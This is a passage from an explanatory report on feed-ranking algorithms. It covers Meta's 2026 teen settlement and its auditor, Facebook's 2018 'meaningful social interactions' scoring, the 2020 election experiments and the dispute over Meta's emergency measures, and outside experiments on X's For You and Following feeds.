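Meta will have to accept an independent auditor, chosen jointly by the company and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. The auditor will have access to the staff, systems, raw data and internal communications needed to judge whether Meta is carrying out the agreement. This access will provide much better evidence than a company's own filing. For example, if a teenager selects the chronological feed, the auditor can compare Meta's code with its records of what the teenager saw.

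The auditor can report concerns directly to the committee. If it finds a "material weakness", Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor's other recommendations are non-binding. The auditor could therefore make Meta plan a repair if it found the setting broken, but could only suggest a better default if it found that the setting worked and almost nobody used it.

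Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to rely on the states to tell them whether Meta was complying. KGI wants companies to publish audited experimental results. A public summary could show how many teenagers chose the feed and whether their time on the apps changed, while protecting users' data and Meta's trade secrets. The privacy group EPIC says the audits last five years, and EFF says the settlement lasts ten, so the states would have to rely on other evidence for the second half.

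If Meta leaves Florida out of the changes, researchers might not have to wait for the auditor. They could record teenagers' sleep in Florida and neighbouring Georgia before and after the night-time block begins. A larger improvement in Georgia would suggest that the restrictions helped. The evidence would be weaker than that from a randomized experiment, because the two states have different laws and events could affect them differently. The comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of the feed option, because many other restrictions start at around the same time.

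### TikTok's deal with Alabama

About a month after Meta settled, TikTok reached an agreement with Alabama. Keller (2026) compares the two agreements in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. She reports that some of the wording is identical but considers TikTok's product commitments fairly weak beside Meta's. Alabama released the TikTok agreement late on a Friday as an unsearchable PDF, and it drew much less attention than Meta's.

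Alabama receives $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok, for a total of $300 million. If Meta's competitors accept similar obligations, Meta will pay the extra money, block the apps for longer at night and tighten the daily limit. Keller says she has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its rivals.

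Common rules across platforms could help, since a teenager who reaches Instagram's limit can open TikTok. But these contingent payments reward officials for spreading the terms, whether or not the terms work. The states have no financial reason to find out whether the night-time block fails or whether a different feed would do more good. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, also warned Hendrix that this approach could keep out new platforms built on something other than engagement. A state could instead tie part of a company's payment to a measured result, such as lower regret among a random sample of teenagers, though an independent researcher would have to measure it.

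### Design, speech and the First Amendment

Critics object that the states used settlements to obtain terms that the First Amendment would have stopped them from imposing by law. Keller calls the deals an apparent "work-around". A company can ask a court to strike down a statute, as Meta did in California, but once it signs a settlement it has agreed to obey. Meta gave up little on ranking, since it could keep the personalized feed as the default.

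The states answer that they are regulating the design of a product, not what people say on it. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026) describes the lawsuit this way. In June 2026 the court refused Meta's request to end the case before trial, which let the claims go ahead but did not decide that every remedy in the settlement would be constitutional. Jackson notes that a New Mexico judge ordered some similar changes in a separate case against Meta.

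The states' argument fits some terms much better than others. A ban on notifications at night applies equally to a football score and a political speech. A chronological feed doesn't depend on the content of posts either, and the settlement makes it optional for users. But Meta also promised to keep "age inappropriate" content from teenagers, which does depend on a post's content. EFF fears that an attorney general could use this promise to press Meta to hide information about sexuality or reproductive health. It points out that Meta has already removed information about abortion medication under its rules on restricted goods, one of the categories in the agreement.

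Ranking itself is the hardest part to classify. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A company that ranks purely by engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that adds its own judgments about quality. West, Novelli and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech*, suggest that legislation could treat these systems as commercial speech. American courts let governments regulate commercial speech, such as advertising, more closely than political speech.

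The Knight-Georgetown Institute's goal may be easier to defend in court than a list of approved content, because users would set the standard through their own answers and choices. But a court could still see an order to rank by those answers as interference with a company's editorial decisions, or an order to publish weights as compelled speech. The institute concedes that its proposals might not survive a challenge.

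Users also have rights, including the right to receive lawful speech. Meta can give up its own freedom to arrange a feed, but the teenagers who will lose access after midnight did not agree to the settlement. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it is not clear whether any user can challenge the settlement in court. If a state passed the same limit as a law, a teenager could at least try to challenge it in court.

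## Facebook's 2018 change and the 2020 election experiments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its feed to improve users' wellbeing. No law required this, and the company, now called Meta, has changed its feeds many times since, but few changes to a recommender have left so much evidence. Leaked memos describe how Facebook turned the goal into numbers and what its staff noticed afterwards. Around the 2020 American election, outside academics ran randomized experiments on the feed with Meta's help.

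### "Meaningful social interactions"

Fortune (2018) reported that Zuckerberg told his product teams to stop concentrating on relevant content and to help people have "more meaningful social interactions". The feed would favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers and brands. Mosseri (2018), who headed the feed, said in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the feed would be "less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook but to value that time more.

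*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found a second motive: staff feared that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Both motives may have been sincere, but a rise in comments would address only the fear of losing users, not the concern for their well-being.

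Facebook measured success by assigning points to each kind of interaction. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned five. A significant comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook arranged the feed to maximize this "meaningful" interaction.

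Leaving the multipliers aside, a holiday photo with 300 likes and five long comments would earn 450 points, while a political post with 40 likes and 20 long comments would earn 640. The political post's score would be the same if all 20 comments were insults.

A comment is a plausible sign of meaning, since it takes more effort than a like and may start a conversation. Facebook also had a more practical reason to value comments, because they could encourage people to keep posting. According to the television station KEYT, an internal note described experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write after getting each kind of response, which helped them set the points. The experiments could not show whether the conversations did anyone good.

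### What staff measured and what they inferred

During tests in August 2018, time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse. None of these was a direct measure of wellbeing.

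Much of the evidence about anger came from people who needed an audience. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were going viral while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each had counted as a significant comment, they would have been worth as many points as 480,000 likes.

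Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and said "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

These accounts are believable, partly because the parties were admitting to something unflattering. But they are the impressions of people who had reason to blame Facebook; BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Outside figures don't establish that the change was responsible either. A security company counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the constitutional crisis could have made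 people angrier regardless of the algorithm. An analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and "angry" reactions prominent about 14 months after the change, but Nieman Lab, which reported the analysis, cautioned that such content might have risen anyway.

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". They concluded that the heavy weight the ranking gave to reshared material was amplifying angry voices, but they inferred this effect from measurements of what reshares contained.

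They had better evidence about false content. One term in the score, "downstream MSI" (for meaningful social interactions), ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing this term for health and civic posts helped limit the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

In an undated internal post, Facebook employees proposed going further and removing the predicted value of downstream shares for all content, because the software that recognized civic posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk. They planned to measure the effect on misinformation, inflammatory posts, MSI and visits. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took a similar proposal to Zuckerberg in 2020. He was open to testing it, but she told colleagues afterwards, "We wouldn't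 launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In a clear case of Goodhart's law, the company had introduced MSI as a proxy for valuable time and was now using it as a reason to reject a change that might reduce harm.

A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", many of which had been growing for decades. That is fair, but staff had claimed only that the change rewarded anger in news and politics. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, said people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts. Backstrom said the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects.

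### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook tried an explicit signal that covered more than the user's own interests. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiments from an internal summary. Staff asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The posts that reached the most people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way and used it to rank such posts lower in the feed.

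In early tests, users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. According to the staff's summary, the drop in visits was the only disappointing result, and it prompted them to try again.

A second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. That left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, and neither visits nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this version.

The tests show that Facebook could predict users' judgments well enough to change their feeds, but not whether anyone was better off. People may have opened the app less because the feed bored them or because they had less to be angry about. A count of visits cannot distinguish the two, though a follow-up survey might have. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the paper's sources had no authority over such decisions.

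### Three experiments around the 2020 election

That same autumn, 17 academics and a team of Meta researchers were testing whether the feed affected people's politics. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not block the results. The academics took no money from the company. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to observe it, called the work "rigorous" but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) quotes both judgments.

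Participants were American adults who had agreed to take part and could withdraw. They answered several surveys. Each experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared a changed feed with Facebook's usual one. The researchers were especially interested in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and the other.

The figures for the first two experiments come from the project team's summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), and the rounded sample sizes come from *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment.

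| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what people saw on Facebook | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Political content rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%. Uncivil posts fell by 43%. | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Political news fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. | No significant change in polarization, but people knew less about the news |
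| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | The share from like-minded sources was 36.2%, against 53.7% in the usual feed. | No measurable change in eight attitudes, including affective polarization |

The chronological feed also cut the time people spent on the platform by about a fifth. Participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time a day than the average American who used the platform monthly, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. People with the chronological feed saw less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources. Teenagers who choose a chronological feed under Meta's 2026 settlement may face a similar trade-off.

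Removing reshares was a far more drastic step than Facebook's own staff had proposed. Andrew Guess of Princeton, who led the study, explained that reshares carry some misleading posts but even more news from trustworthy sources, so people saw less of both when reshares were removed.

In the third experiment, the researchers lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's politics, including posts unrelated to politics. On a typical day, people in the changed group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. Many of the replacement posts came from sources without a clear leaning, but posts from the other side also rose, from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed. People were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that they missed seeing more of them.

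Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight attitudes. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Seven of the eight estimated effects were 0.03 or less. The researchers also found no effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans, across 272 comparisons.

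### Why attitudes may not have moved

One explanation is that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw in the feed. People also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites, and by the autumn of an election year many have already made up their minds. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know whether three months was too short or whether the platforms had already had their effect over many years.

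The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* compares the experiments' effects, which were less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a nationwide rise in affective polarization of 1.1 standard deviations. It concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to that rise, though it sees other reasons to doubt that social media did. If small effects built up over a decade, a study lasting one autumn could easily miss them.

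A more basic difficulty is that the experiments changed the feed for only a few thousand Americans. The Polish party changed its posts because Facebook had changed the ranking for everyone, but a party or publisher would not write differently for so few people. Participants therefore chose from the same supply of posts as before, and their friends kept the usual feed and went on sharing what it showed them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues for this reason that randomized trials are better suited to studying effects on separate individuals than effects on a whole society, such as polarization.

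The experiments are therefore good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months during that election had little effect on that person's politics. They do not show whether the 2018 change made public debate angrier, and the result may not hold for other platforms. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on X in which switching the algorithm on shifted political opinions.

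### The dispute over the usual feed

Before the election, Facebook prepared "break glass" measures in case people contested the result. Several days after the vote, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to secret scores that rated the quality of news publishers. Roose and colleagues report that CNN and NPR became more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

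In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 such measures during the study of the chronological feed, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The measures changed the usual feed, which served as the baseline, partway through the study.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate Meta dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sources. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November. Guess and colleagues had found that this share was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of that gap.

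The chronological feed contained 68.8% more untrustworthy content than the usual feed. Without the emergency measures, the difference would have been about 46%, by a rough calculation. This assumes that the measures cut such content in the usual feed by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, from 3 November, and had no effect on the chronological feed. The reduction in the usual feed would then average about 13% over the whole experiment.

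The 24% is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently, that the periods do not match exactly, and that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate. They compared the same feed before and after a date, without a control group, so they cannot prove that the measures caused the whole drop.

Guess and his co-authors defined their baseline as Facebook's algorithm as it operated during the study, and random assignment still made the comparison fair. They also acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system as the alternative. But that caveat concerns the feed they tested against the baseline, so readers could not learn from it that the baseline had changed. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a later exchange, critics objected that none of the original publications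 had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

The editors of Science, which had published the paper, responded to the criticism with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, they wanted to add a more prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions.

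The measures probably affected the experiments differently. A chronological feed ignores ranking scores, so a change to those scores would mostly have reached the comparison group. In the study of like-minded sources, both groups had ranked feeds, so the measures presumably reached both. Nyhan and colleagues write that the control feed "was not systematically altered". The researchers did not alter it, but Meta altered feeds for everyone. The study's comparison remains fair, but it applies to a feed under emergency conditions. The researchers also measured attitudes only from 4 November onward. If Facebook's normal ranking divides people more than the emergency version did, none of these surveys would have detected it.

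Meta had planned the changes months ahead for another purpose, and nobody has shown that it made them to influence the research. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, the senior critic, applauded them in a statement from University College Dublin because they suggest that Facebook can reduce misinformation when it wants to. But he and his co-authors note that a company that knows researchers are studying it could improve its feed until they leave. The academics had registered their plans in advance, while Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. The public still does not know the exact timing or effects of most of the 63 measures.

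Outside researchers who use a company's control group therefore need to know what that group saw. The company could keep the control group on a fixed version of the ranker, but in 2020 that would have meant withholding a safeguard from thousands of people during a dangerous few weeks. Giving researchers a dated list of every ranking change and a record of the posts each group received would be easier. Guess and his co-authors could then have reported results separately for the weeks before and after the emergency began.

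### What Meta's feeds rank on now

Facebook no longer uses the 2018 points or the 2020 emergency ranking. Meta later sharply cut political content in Facebook's feed, found that engagement did not rise as a result, and gradually restored some of it, according to documents that Social Media Today described.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. The ranker's predictions include whether the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, follow a link or tap "show more", and how strongly the user wants to interact with the person who posted it. For suggested posts, Meta lists predictions of how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like, share, privately send or screenshot it. Meta doesn't publish the weights for either set of predictions, so people outside the company can't tell how many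 likes a comment is worth today.

In 2018 Zuckerberg wanted people to watch less video passively and see more from their friends. Facebook now also has a feed of short videos, which may come from creators the user does not follow, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*. Users can open a separate tab to see only posts from accounts they follow, newest first.

*Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Facebook began asking people directly what they would like to see. Users can add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). A user who asks for less politics can count the political posts before and after. To find out whether the request caused any drop, Meta would have to compare people whose requests took effect at once with people whose requests it delayed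 for a few days.

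## Three outside experiments on X's feed

The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 needed Meta to change people's feeds, and Meta altered the comparison feed partway through the study. Other researchers have studied X without the company's help. One team asked users to rate the posts that the site's algorithm picked for them. Another used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down. A third paid people to use either X's personalized feed, For You, or its chronological feed, Following. All three teams measured how people felt about the other political side, and their results differed.

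### Rating what the algorithm picked

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a few months before the site became X. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for each person and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. Some took part up to four times, giving 1,730 usable surveys, according to the 2023 preprint of the same title.

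Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they judged whether it attacked the opposite side and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose compared with the newest ones.

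| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the opposite political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

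A difference of 0.47 would move a typical user from the 50th percentile for anger to about the 68th, judging by how much the averages for the newest tweets varied between users.

The algorithm's tweets made people feel more of all four emotions, although the researchers had expected them to leave people happier and less angry. People liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall but liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own trials had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to whether people wanted the political tweets they were shown. Participants may have read anger into tweets they disagreed with, but the researchers got similar results when they asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the questions about the tweets themselves.

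Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by explicit signals, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This set contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's choice. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would have seen fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many on Republicans. The new ranking also made no significant difference to how people felt about either side.

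This is a problem for proposals, such as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's, to make feeds follow users' considered wishes, because many people apparently don't mind hostility aimed at their opponents. The researchers found a partial remedy. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets had equal scores. Choosing the less hostile of two tied tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

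Nobody used either of these re-ranked feeds, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half the tweets in the pool. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil posts from opponents. Part of the drop in anger also results from the method itself, because someone angered by a tweet will often say they don't want more like it. The study is good evidence of what the algorithm showed people and how they immediately reacted, but it did not track whether those reactions lasted.

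### Moving hostile posts up or down

To find out whether hostile posts change people's feelings, researchers have to change how many of those posts people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method.

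Participants installed an extension in their web browser. When they opened For You, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered them in about three seconds. The server first identified political posts. A large language model then checked each one for eight features:

- animosity toward the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
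- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from opponents
- biased judgments about politically contested facts

A post that showed at least four of the eight traits counted as hostile. For example, a post would count if the writer called the other party's voters traitors (animosity), told readers not to befriend them (social distance), rejected any compromise with their leaders (opposition to cooperation) and wanted the army to keep them out of power (support for undemocratic practices). Ordinary criticism of a tax plan would not count.

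The researchers ran two trials at the same time, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the server moved hostile posts down. In the other, with 529, it inserted hostile posts that matched each participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Both trials lasted ten days, and the server did not change anyone's feed for the first three.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had not removed any posts. People who scrolled far enough could still find the demoted posts, but a post's position strongly affects whether anyone reads it. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that moving a post in a simulated Reddit feed from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of someone choosing it by about 40%. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

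Moving hostile posts down cut the number people saw by 91.2% compared with the control group. The day after the trial, these participants rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding hostile posts raised exposure to them by 23.1% and made ratings 2.48 degrees cooler. In short surveys inside the feed, anger, also on a 100-point scale, fell by about five points with fewer hostile posts and rose by about five with more. Sadness moved the same way, by about four points. The day after the trial, neither group differed significantly from its controls in reported emotions.

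The researchers compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. This gives a sense of scale, but nobody knows whether the change lasted beyond the next day, so it doesn't show that three years of polarization were undone. The comparison also leaves out people's feelings about their own party, which affective polarization includes.

The two trials had similar estimated effects even though they changed exposure by very different amounts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile before the changes. At that rate, one group saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other saw about four more. The inserted posts may have had a stronger effect per post because they came from outside a person's usual feed, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. Each true effect could plausibly be anywhere from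 almost zero to more than four degrees.

In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, and conclude that any effect on engagement is probably small. That conclusion is less certain than they suggest, because people shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but a real drop of more than a third in the repost rate would matter to the company.

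A platform that adopted this method would also have to defend its definition of hostility. To detect a biased judgment about a contested fact, for example, a language model has to rely on some account of the facts. The effect on feelings did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but the model could still have demoted more posts from one side than the other. The researchers published their eight features, so critics can check for this by applying them to a sample of posts and counting the matches from each side.

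### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues changed which feed people used on X without altering its ranking. In July 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the same feed, which let them measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

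| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calling criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not holding a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures in the table are percentage points. Those in the middle column are statistically significant and those in the last column are not. On an index of all the political attitudes, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result for switching off rules out a shift back toward liberal views of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers,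 called this asymmetry the most striking finding, as PsyPost reported in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026).

The researchers recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants to see what the algorithm did. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of For You and 14.6% of Following. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33.0% and 32.0%, presumably because more of the participants were Democrats. The difference was much larger for posts from news organizations, which made up 26.7% of Following but 11.3% of For You. Posts from political activists and entertainers were more common in For You.

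Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. Those who switched to For You began to follow conservative activists they found there. Their Following feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the Following feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who has used For You for years probably already follows such accounts, so they will still see many of them after going back to Following. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so also stopped seeing the accounts they followed there, had somewhat more effect on their politics.

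This would also help explain why switching to a chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment did not change attitudes. But no participant in the X study switched in both directions. The people who switched to the algorithmic feed had chosen the chronological one before the study, and perhaps they were easier to influence for some other reason. The researchers got the same result after adjusting for age, education, race and similar differences, though they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could matter. A better test would assign people to a feed at random when they first join X and switch half of them later.

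If the explanation is right, the popular remedy of letting people turn off personalization would help those who switch later less than those who turn it off from the start. People who switch later would also need to review the accounts they follow. China and the EU both require platforms to offer a feed without personalization, and Meta must offer American teenagers a chronological one.

Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, opinions about current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. The shift in opinions seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

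### Why the answers differ

| Study | Dates | What the researchers compared | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | February 2023 | The algorithm's tweets and the newest tweets, rated one by one | Worse right after the algorithm's tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues | July–September 2023 | The algorithmic and chronological feeds, over seven weeks | No significant change |
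| Piccardi and colleagues | Summer 2024 | X's usual algorithmic feed and the same feed with hostile posts moved | Warmer with fewer hostile posts, cooler with more |

Gauthier and colleagues tested directly whether the algorithm drives people apart. When they switched the whole algorithm on, affective polarization did not change. The first and last of these results together might suggest otherwise, because the algorithm picks hostile posts and hostile posts make people colder toward the other party.

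One possible reason for the null result is that the reactions fade. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet while people were looking at it, and Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement one day after the feed returned to normal. But people who switched to For You in 2023 were still using it when they answered the final survey, so fading alone can explain the null result only if they had grown used to the posts.

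The strength of the change seems more important. The browser extension removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from view, for people who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Switching between X's two feeds changed many things at once, and some of those changes may have cancelled each other out. The For You feed added angry posts but also entertainment, which might leave less room for quarrels. The 2024 campaign may also have made people more sensitive to hostile posts.

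The 2023 study could also have missed a small effect. Its estimate for switching the algorithm on has a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations, calculated from the published figures. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial on several platforms, found an average effect of only 0.03 on its index of polarization. An effect of that size falls within that margin, although the two studies' indexes contain different questions.

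The different baselines also limit what can be concluded about X from each study. The extension experiment used For You as its baseline, so it shows that people felt warmer toward opponents when the extension removed most of the hostility from that feed. It does not show that X's algorithm put the hostility there, since a chronological feed might contain just as much. Ordering platforms to offer a chronological feed therefore looks like a weak measure for a government that wants less hostility between parties. The evidence for demoting hostile posts is stronger, but a law requiring it would need an official definition of hostility and, in the United States, would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

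### What X's published code adds

The researchers did not need X's code to measure what people saw or how they felt, but the code can help explain why the feed favours certain posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm amplified Elon Musk's tweets and showed people fewer from Reuters and the New York Times. They cite a news report from the same month saying Musk had created a special system to show people his tweets first. Users' ratings can't show whether the cause was such a system or an ordinary ranker responding to Musk's popularity. An explicit rule in the code would settle the question if X published that part and was really using it.

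Political tilt is harder to find this way, because a ranker can produce it without any code that mentions politics. If conservative activists attract more replies than other accounts, a ranker that rewards replies will promote their posts.

The ranker that Twitter published in 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. X released the code of a new system on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the new system uses the architecture of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, and Musk promised to publish updates every four weeks with notes on the changes.

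The new system's preferences are inside a trained model, so the code reveals little without that model. The May 2026 release included only a small demonstration model, not the one X uses, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an anonymous web page based partly on language models' readings of the code. The page counted only two recorded sets of changes. Updates every four weeks since January should have produced more, although X may have merged them.

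To work out the order of posts, an outsider needs the model's predictions as well as the weights that X published in August. Suppose post A has a predicted 2% chance of a reply and 10% chance of a like, while post B has 1% and 30%. With the 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.285, so A comes first. If the reply weight falls to 5.0, its level in August, and the like weight stays at 0.5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.20, so B comes first. But an outsider who sees A on top can't infer that X is using the old weights, because A would also come first under the new ones if the model had predicted its reply chance to be above 3%.

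To reproduce one person's feed, an outsider would need not only the source code but also the trained model, that person's history on X, the posts available at the time and the settings X was using, including any trial it had placed the person in. The outsider could then rerun a past request and check whether the posts came out in the same order. The outside reviewers whom Musk has promised to invite could do this with enough access. Cryptographic methods might one day prove which code X runs without reviewers having to visit.

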